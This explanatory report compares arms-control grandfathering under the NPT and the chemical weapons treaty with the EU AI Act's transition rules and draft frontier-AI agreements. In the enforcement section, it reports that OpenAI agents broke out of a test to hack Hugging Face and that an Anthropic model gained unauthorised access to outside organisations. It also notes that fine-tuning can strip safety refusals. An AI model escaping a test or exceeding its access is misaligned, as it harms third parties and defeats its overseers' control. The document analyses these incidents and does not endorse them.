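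*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Most of the cuts came from agreements and parallel decisions by Washington and Moscow, which still own almost 86% of the total. The last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. The world total is still falling, but only because the two countries are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, partly because researchers revised their estimate for Russia.

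The case for the NPT rests mainly on the countries that never built a bomb. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but nine have them today. Some of the others did not want nuclear weapons or relied on American protection, so the treaty deserves only part of the credit.

### The four nuclear-armed states without recognition

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but missed the cut-off date for recognition as nuclear-weapon states. None can join the treaty with that status unless the date is changed, which would require an amendment approved by a majority of all parties, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board.

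- **India** refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. It exploded its first device in 1974 and described the test as peaceful. The label would have made no difference under the treaty, which covers any nuclear explosive device.
- **Pakistan** tied its position to India's and tested its first weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India had tested again.
- **Israel** neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Historians think it had assembled a crude device by mid-1967.
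- **North Korea** joined in 1985 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it was to take effect, and announced in January 2003 that it needed only one more day to leave. It first tested a weapon in 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out, and the figure of 191 parties includes North Korea.

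A fixed date in the past prevents countries from qualifying by building a bomb quickly, but it also means that a country that has built one since then must disarm to join. South Africa dismantled its six weapons before joining in 1991, but by then its security had improved and white rule was ending. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb soon after, so India would probably have wanted its own under any treaty.

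Israel's position has also caused disputes among the treaty's members. Arab members have long pressed for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, where Israel is the only nuclear-armed state. At the 2015 review conference, the United States blocked agreement over a proposal for talks on such a zone.

### The 2008 exemption for India

Under Article III of the NPT, parties may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only under IAEA safeguards, which are the agency's inspections and accounting. The rule also covers sales to countries outside the treaty. But safeguards on the supplied items alone could satisfy it, so such a country could run an inspected reactor in one place and make bombs in another.

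India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export rules. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. This largely shut India, Pakistan and Israel out of the market.

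In September 2008, after pressure from the United States, the group's 45 members agreed unanimously to exempt India. India promised to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and to tighten its export controls. It kept its weapons, left the other eight reactors uninspected and stayed out of the NPT.

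Supporters argued that India was never going to disarm, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than continuing a boycott that had not changed India's position. Critics replied that India was getting the treaty's main commercial benefit while staying outside it and keeping its weapons. They also expected imported uranium for power stations to free India's own scarce uranium for bombs.

The inspections were a real gain, but the halt in testing was not, because India had already announced it in 1998. The exemption also led Pakistan to ask for the same treatment, which it did not get. China still supplied Pakistan with more reactors, arguing that a deal it had made before joining the suppliers' group in 2004 covered them. In effect, China grandfathered its own exports. Pakistan also cited the exemption when it blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs.

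### Why the chemical weapons treaty has no permanent possessors

In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the United States destroy 98% of its chemical weapons within eight years of a treaty taking effect, and keep the last 2% until every country able to make them had joined. Any such country could then have delayed full American disarmament indefinitely by refusing to join. Developing countries objected to another treaty that, like the NPT, had separate rules for countries that already had the weapons.

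Bush dropped the condition in May 1991 and promised to destroy all American chemical weapons within ten years. The United States could give them up with little risk. In 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons, and American forces had just defeated Iraq without using any. Gas is also much less effective against troops with masks and protective suits, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack.

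India's response to the two treaties suggests that equal terms matter. It refused to join the NPT but ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, admitted to a stockpile it had denied having, and finished destroying it in 2009. But India also valued its nuclear weapons far more than its chemical ones, which may explain most of the difference.

### Staged destruction and the missed deadlines

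The convention entered into force in April 1997. It set four deadlines for destroying the most dangerous category of weapons, which includes those filled with nerve agents and mustard gas:

- 1% within three years
- 20% within five years
- 45% within seven years
- all of them within ten years, by April 2007

The other parties could extend the final deadline, but not beyond April 2012. The early targets revealed delays years before that deadline, which the Mine Ban Treaty's single four-year deadline cannot do. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, also checked the declared stocks and watched their destruction.

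Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, and both missed even the extended deadline for destroying their stockpiles.

| State | Finished | After the original deadline | After the last permitted deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | September 2017 | 10 years | 5 years |
| United States | July 2023 | 16 years | 11 years |

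Russia was short of money and met the first target, destroying 1% of its chemical weapons, about three years late. The United States and other countries paid for part of its programme. The United States had destroyed about 90% of its own stock by early 2012, but the rest was in Colorado and Kentucky, where residents had fought plans to burn it. Congress told the army to look at other methods, and the plants took years to build.

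In December 2011 the parties voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the work continue past the final deadline with closer reporting. The other parties had little choice, because the plants could not safely destroy the weapons any faster and neither country was trying to keep a usable force. Destruction missed the convention's firm deadline but continued afterward.

Destruction under the Chemical Weapons Convention covered only the stocks that governments had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, six months after Russia announced that it had finished destroying its declared stocks.

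### Trade restrictions on non-members

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and restricts trade in each differently. The table follows *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by two OPCW officials, Rautenbach and Kumar.

| List | Examples | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, ricin | Banned |
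| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing and in making mustard gas | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed if the receiving state certifies the end use and promises not to pass them on |

The Schedule 2 ban took effect after three years, which gave countries time to join before they lost access. Until then, exporters needed the same kind of certificate as for Schedule 3. Parties also may not buy Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members. The bans are part of the treaty, whereas the American government can change its export controls on AI chips on its own.

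The trade bans probably put little pressure on most non-members. Ordinary manufacturers do not need sarin, companies do not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large commercial quantities, and the ban on them exempts some diluted products and packaged consumer goods. Trade in the chemicals that industry uses most can continue with the required paperwork.

Enforcement also depends on national law. In *Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention*, King found that France had outlawed Schedule 2 trade with non-members and that Australia could forbid it as a condition of a factory's permit. But she cites an OPCW survey from the mid-2000s in which only 53 parties, 32% of the total, had sufficiently comprehensive laws.

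### Whether the restrictions drew states in

Rautenbach and Kumar write that the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade measures helped promote universal membership, but offer no evidence. The best evidence comes from the United States, which signed the convention in 1993 but was still debating ratification in April 1997.

Clinton's officials warned that the restrictions would hurt American companies. The rules were "designed to pressure rogue states to join", according to the White House fact sheet *Industry, business support CWC*, but they would apply to the United States if the Senate refused to ratify the treaty. William Reinsch, the senior official in charge of export controls, told a Senate hearing that allies would then have to restrict trade with American firms (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). The main chemical industry association estimated that $600 million a year in sales was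 at risk, according to another White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

These were campaign documents, and the sum was only about 1% of American chemical exports at the time. But opponents of the treaty also accepted that the restrictions mattered. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that the treaty was unverifiable, but acknowledged that chemical exporters would face stricter limits if the United States stayed out, and suggested that trade might explain why they supported it. Smaller firms had less to gain. Kevin Kearns, who spoke for mainly family-owned companies, told the Senate that an inspection could cost a business up to $500,000.

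The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it entered into force. Approval required 67 votes, so the industry's support could have been decisive if it won over eight senators. But senators also had a reason unrelated to trade to act that month, because the United States would have lost its say in setting up the OPCW if it had ratified late.

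Membership figures are less informative. The convention began with 87 parties and had 145 by April 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), and 183 by April 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008). The Schedule 2 ban may have pressed countries to join, but membership could also have grown because countries without chemical weapons took time to ratify and the OPCW campaigned for them to do it.

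The restrictions do not seem to have persuaded countries with military reasons to stay out. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a settlement with Britain and the United States, and Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Israel, whose large chemical industry gives it more to lose than most outsiders, has signed but not ratified. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Egypt links the issue to Israel's nuclear weapons. Trade pressure probably worked best on governments that had no strong objection to joining and whose companies wanted them to join.

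### The 2017 nuclear ban and the three approaches compared

Frustration with the NPT's lack of progress led non-nuclear states to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. It bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to do so.

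The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and urged all other states to join, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The members also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They can help victims without the nuclear powers, but they need those powers to join in order to reduce the number of warheads.

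| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing possessors | Five may keep their weapons, with no deadline | All must destroy them, on a timetable | All must destroy them if they join |
| Parties | 191, counting North Korea | 193 | 75 |
| Possessors outside | India, Pakistan, Israel; North Korea disputed | Possibly North Korea, Egypt and Israel | All nine |
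| Main resentment | Five states' lasting privilege and slow disarmament | Late destruction by Russia and the United States | Nuclear states reject the ban's aims |
| Weapons left | About 12,187 warheads worldwide | No known declared stocks; undeclared ones remain possible | The same 12,187 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best results in the table. It attracted as many states as the NPT without giving any of them permanent privileges, and complaints about the late destruction of stockpiles lost most of their force once Russia and the United States had finished. Complaints about the NPT have no similar end point because its privileges don't expire.

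But timed destruction worked for chemical weapons largely because the main possessors had already decided they could do without them. The nuclear ban offers a similar arrangement, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has accepted it. A state can join while it still has nuclear weapons, but it must take them off operational status immediately and destroy them under an agreed plan within ten years, the limit set by the parties.

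## The EU AI Act's rules for models already on the market

The EU AI Act of 2024, a binding law, gives older AI models extra time to comply. Companies that released a general-purpose model in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, while companies that release one later must comply from the start. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Act also uses trade to influence outsiders, because developers outside the EU must follow it to supply a model there.

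The Act requires developers to document, test and report on their general-purpose models, but it does not ban the models. The delay therefore postpones paperwork and safety work, unlike the delay the United States wanted in Oslo, which would have postponed giving up the weapon.

### What developers have to do

The Act distinguishes models from systems, which are products built with AI, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants. A model's "provider" is the company or other body that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

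The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give information to companies that build products on their models. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are usually exempt from the first two duties.

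The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) has it. Providers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Open-source models above this threshold are not exempt.

### Article 111 after the 2026 amendments

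Article 111 sets the rules for AI already on the market. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed parts of it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The table is based on the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

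| AI already on the market | Cut-off date | When it must comply | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change | Cut-off was 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant design change | Cut-off was 2 August 2026 |
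| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As in the two rows above | By 2 August 2030 in any case | Deadline unchanged |
| Parts of large EU databases, such as those for visas | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 | No |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for marking their output as AI-generated | New rule |

General-purpose models have a transition period with a fixed end. Most older high-risk systems are closer to being permanently grandfathered, since a private company can keep using one indefinitely if it does not change the design. Neither arrangement permits uses that the Act bans.

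The protection for high-risk systems also covers copies that have not been made yet. According to the amendments, once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling others of the same "type and model" without meeting the new requirements. The deferral in Amended Protocol II was narrower because it covered only mines that armies already had.

The EU postponed the dates because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The delay also extended the protection for existing systems to more of them. A hiring system that reaches the market in November 2027 now counts as an existing system, although it would have missed the original cutoff by more than a year.

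### Older models whose training cannot be redone

Some duties concern things a developer did years ago. For example, a company that trained a model on billions of web pages in 2023 and kept poor records of them cannot now honor the objections that website owners had made.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this problem. Providers of models from before August 2025 do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" particular data, in three situations:

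- They cannot do so for actions performed in the past.
- Some of the information about the training data is no longer available.
- Retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

A provider that relies on one of these must disclose and justify it in its copyright policy and its summary of the training content. In an earlier draft, the Commission promised a collaborative approach to older models but did not say whether companies had to retrain them, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

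This relief has no end date, so part of the otherwise temporary exemption is permanent. France and South Korea took a similar position on the Geneva mine protocol when they declared that it did not oblige them to replace mines already in the ground. For AI models, though, the permanent part is small. From August 2027 a company must test a finished model, guard its weights and report incidents, and it can do all of this without knowing exactly what went into the training.

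The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will follow its own interpretation.

### When a modified model counts as new

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its release (train it further on a smaller set of data) and publish updated versions. Whether an updated version counts as a new model depends mainly on who made it.

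The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training that builds its general abilities, and that anything the original developer later makes from that run is the same model. The extra time until August 2027 covers the model's whole life, so a much-improved version released in 2026 can keep the later deadline if it comes from a model released before the cut-off. High-risk systems, by contrast, lose their protection if their design changes significantly.

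The Commission had a good reason to define a model this broadly, because developers must assess a model's risks throughout its life and cannot treat each update as a separate product with new documentation. But the same definition makes the cut-off date easier to exploit.

Someone other than the original provider who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

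The limit is a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. With a single fixed number, small changes to large models would count as new models and big changes to small ones would not.

A modifier who passes the limit must document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on all the safety duties for the modified model.

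A third of the original compute is a very high threshold, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach it today. But fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of that compute can change what a model does, for example by training an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Commission could still treat such a version as a new model, since the compute figure is only a guide, but it says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

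### An example with two models and a fine-tuned version

Suppose an American company trains Model A with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in the EU in March 2025. In August 2025 the company is training Model B in a new pre-training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and it releases Model B that November. A fine-tuned version of Model A appears in June 2026. Models A and B both exceed the threshold for systemic risk.

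| Model | On the EU market | Who has the provider's duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | March 2025 | The company | By 2 August 2027 |
| Model B | November 2025 | The company | From release, with notification by 16 August 2025 |
| Model A, fine-tuned by the company | June 2026 | The company | By 2 August 2027 |
| Model A, fine-tuned by another firm with 2 × 10^24 FLOP | June 2026 | The other firm has none | Not applicable |
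| Model A, fine-tuned by another firm with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | June 2026 | The other firm | From release |

For Model A, the company has until August 2027 to write the documentation, publish the training summary and put the safety measures in place. If it withdraws the model before then, it will probably never have to do any of this.

Model B's duties began before its release. The Commission expected companies that were training a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission within two weeks. The training summary was due as soon as Model B reached the market, under the rule for new models described in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The Commission could not fine the company until 2 August 2026, so these duties were binding but carried no penalty for the first nine months.

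The deadline for a fine-tuned version of Model A can depend on who does the fine-tuning. The threshold for a new model is a third of Model A's compute, or 10^25 FLOP. The firm that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP is well below this, but the firm that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has made a new model. The guidelines do not explicitly say that this firm loses Model A's later deadline, but it is a different provider, and its model reached the market after the cut-off. The original company could do the same training and still have until August 2027.

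### The exclusion for military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry, an intelligence agency or a private contractor runs them. This is largely because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. The 2026 amendments did not change the exclusion.

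The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army uses a commercial chatbot, the developer must still follow the Act for its civilian customers. If police start doing ordinary law enforcement with a system built for the army, the Act applies to that use.

The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention models, so it is less clear whether it covers a general-purpose model trained only for a defence ministry. The Act might not apply to such a model anyway if no one ever puts it on the market.

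This exemption seriously weakens the Act as a precedent for arms control. Because it depends on a system's use rather than its age, it never expires. It also leaves out the uses that rival governments would most want to limit in each other. The mine ban has no such exemption. However, the EU was regulating products and had little legal power over its members' armies.

A second exclusion matters nearly as much for frontier models. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company can therefore experiment with its most capable model in private with few duties under the Act. However, the Commission counts a model as on the market if the developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others, or that affects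 the rights of people in the EU.

### How the Act reaches foreign developers

The Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider does this when it first offers the model there, free or paid, through an online interface, a download, a cloud service or an app. Before doing so, providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is open-source and has no systemic risk.

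The rule also covers indirect sales. Suppose a Chinese developer supplies a model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The Chinese developer is then the model's provider under EU law. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where others may distribute or use the model, the Singaporean firm becomes the provider instead.

The AI Act places conditions on companies, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits put pressure on governments. The Act therefore doesn't need the agreement of the United States or China, and an American developer can comply even if its government dislikes the law. But the Act does little about models that stay off the European market. A developer can sell those models elsewhere, or to its own country's army, without following the rules.

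The Act probably has the most influence over companies that host their models and have many paying European customers, because the Commission can threaten their income from those customers. A small foreign group that posts model weights online and has no staff or sales in Europe has much less to lose.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, order changes or a recall, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

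The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A week later the Commission confirmed it had written to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models and others copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

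Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent each company a formal request, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

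Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The exclusion for testing before release is an obvious argument that it doesn't, but the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with pre-training and include cyberattacks related to a model among the serious incidents that companies must report. The answer could matter more than the date rules, because it affects whether the Commission can act on a dangerous model before anyone outside the company uses it.

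On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since older general-purpose models had almost another year to comply and the main rules on high-risk systems did not yet apply.

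Critics think the Commission has been too passive. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026). The same article, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had named the national contact point due in August 2025. National authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, so these delays support the EU's explanation for postponing those rules and suggest that the new dates could slip again.

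The requests show that the EU can formally question American companies without their government's consent, but not yet that it can make a company change or withdraw a model, which would be much harder.

### Whether the extra time was justified

The best argument for the two-year delay is that businesses had already built products on the older models, and an immediate deadline might have forced developers to withdraw models because of missing records. The delay's drawbacks also shrink with time because developers replace frontier models quickly. Many hosted models from early 2025 will be obsolete or gone by August 2027. That second argument is weaker for open-weight models, which people can keep running, and for new versions built on an old pre-training run.

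The delay may seem unfair to newcomers, because an established company could keep selling its older model under the later deadline while a rival that entered the market in September 2025 had to comply immediately. The Commission partly anticipated this by promising "particular consideration" to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk. It also could not fine anyone for the first year, which reduced the newcomers' disadvantage.

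The terms for high-risk systems are harder to defend. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said that postponing the rules while exempting older systems created "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained*. A company could put a system on the market before the new cut-off and stay exempt until it made a significant change. Most software needs regular updates, so fewer systems may stay exempt permanently than the text allows. But the rule gives companies a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even when a redesign would make it safer.

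The Act's main fault for general-purpose models is that it sets one deadline for different duties. Reconstructing old training records is slow and sometimes impossible, which justifies a long delay. But developers can test a model, secure its weights and report serious incidents without those records, and an older model can be as dangerous as a new one with the same abilities. The EU could have required these safety measures within a few months and kept the 2027 deadline for the records.

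## Proposed limits on frontier AI and the talks of 2026

No international treaty limits frontier AI models. Researchers have drafted possible agreements, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Most of these efforts concern new models or better communication, and would leave existing models in service.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. The draft would stop the training of larger models until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. Finke assumes a similar limit and asks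 how it should end. Under another proposal, middle powers (countries with some influence over AI but little chance of leading it) would start an agreement without the United States or China.

| Proposal or decision | Status | Limit on models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Research proposal | People may run them but not train them much further |
| Agreement outlined by Finke | Research proposal | None |
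| Middle-power coalition | Research proposal | Members would restrict AI services from non-members |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced September 2026 | None |
| White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | None announced |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Experts have until late 2028 to write a text | None yet |

### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues' draft, like the EU AI Act, covers models based on their training compute. Above a certain amount of compute, however, the draft bans training, whereas the Act attaches duties to it.

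| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report and approval |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Advance report and approval |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

To get approval for a training run, a developer must open its training code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing, so either country can stop the run.

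The ban on new models starts at 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies had already trained many models above that limit when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models exceeded the limit in mid-2025, and there are more now.

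The draft sets the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. More efficient training methods have also cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that pace, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^24 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. The head of its technical body could lower the compute limits immediately, for 30 days, before the governments in charge had to confirm the change.

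Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what already exists. That treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues' own draft would not make anyone delete a model, so it is much more lenient toward existing models than the treaty was toward existing warships.

### Models trained before the agreement

A model that exists when the agreement takes effect would stay legal, however much compute its training used. Scher and colleagues explain that developers have published the weights of many such models, so governments cannot stop people from using them. The draft limits further training because Scher and colleagues think governments can still prevent large changes to these models.

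This grandfathers existing models indefinitely but limits upgrades to them. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is one hundredth of the threshold above which the EU treats someone else's modification as a new model. The limit also applies to the original developer.

A limit on upgrading existing models would be hard to enforce. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025). Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of them would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which implies about ten weeks to reach 10^23. Two years would deter most people from training a banned new model this way, but ten weeks would hardly deter someone who wants to upgrade an old one. Removing an open-weight model's safety refusals usually takes much less than 10^22 FLOP, so it would need no approval.

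Providers could switch off hosted models, unlike models with published weights, but the draft spares hosted models too. Scher and colleagues want to preserve the benefits of current AI, and in August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They accept that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe in use, an agreement would have to control use as well as training.

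Their judgement needs revisiting because models have become far more capable since then. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were existing models working on a test, and they did not need a new training run to do it.

The draft's cut-off date adds to the problem because it is the day the agreement takes effect, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty used a date that had already passed. Companies would know during the negotiations that the cut-off was coming and would have a strong reason to finish their largest training runs first.

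### Registering and moving the chips

The draft is stricter about existing chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it in a facility that inspectors can visit. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

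Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could monitor them, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy existing chips, so that a country defying the agreement would need longer to build superintelligence, but decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss of useful computing.

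One clause could still force a lawful older model to be shut down. If the technical body decides it cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, which would stop any model running on them.

Whether governments could find a cluster of chips depends mainly on its size. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it takes up a lot of land and uses as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and sales records would be a poor guide to where those are.

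The 120-day deadline therefore looks realistic for large data centres but optimistic for small clusters. The Mine Ban Treaty gives a new party 180 days just to report its mines. Scher and colleagues suggest that the deadline could instead be staged, with 10 days for the largest sites and another 30 days for those above 10,000 chips, but they warn that this would give states more opportunity to hide the rest.

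New chips would be easier to track. According to MIRI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the processors, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Three companies dominate the market for the special memory these processors need. China is building its own supply chain but has made slow progress.

### What inspectors could check about older models

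If older models get special treatment, inspectors have to establish which models were finished before the cut-off. This is easy for an open-weight model, because many people will have dated copies. But a company that keeps its weights private could train a banned model in secret and claim to have finished it earlier. The draft's register would not show whether the claim was true, because it lists chips, not models.

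The weights alone do not show how much compute went into a model. A common estimate multiplies three numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that the model processed in training, and active weights are those it uses for each token. DeepSeek reported about 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector with the weights could confirm the number of active weights but not the number of tokens. Even outside experts with no reason to doubt the developers struggle to estimate such figures. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some well-known models, because companies publish too little.

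Inspectors could test a developer's records by rerunning a short part of the recorded work and comparing the results. The draft lists this among the ways to check how members use their chips after the agreement starts. In principle it could also work for a past training run, if the developer had kept the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. But some developers no longer have all their training data, as the European Commission acknowledged in its guidelines. A successful test would also confirm only the run that the developer had declared, and would not rule out a secret one.

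Some aspects of present use are easier to check than past training. With current methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. Inspectors could have owners install slower cables, which would let a cluster run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a permitted model is doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this kind of monitoring might become impossible if models advance much further before an agreement begins.

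*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a scenario to show how governments might verify limits on AI development without removing an existing model. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States, which has about 80% of the world's AI chips in this scenario. The United States keeps its new system, and China might receive the previous generation of models in return. The older models serve as an incentive to accept the agreement, much as civilian nuclear technology did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

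### How the draft treats non-members

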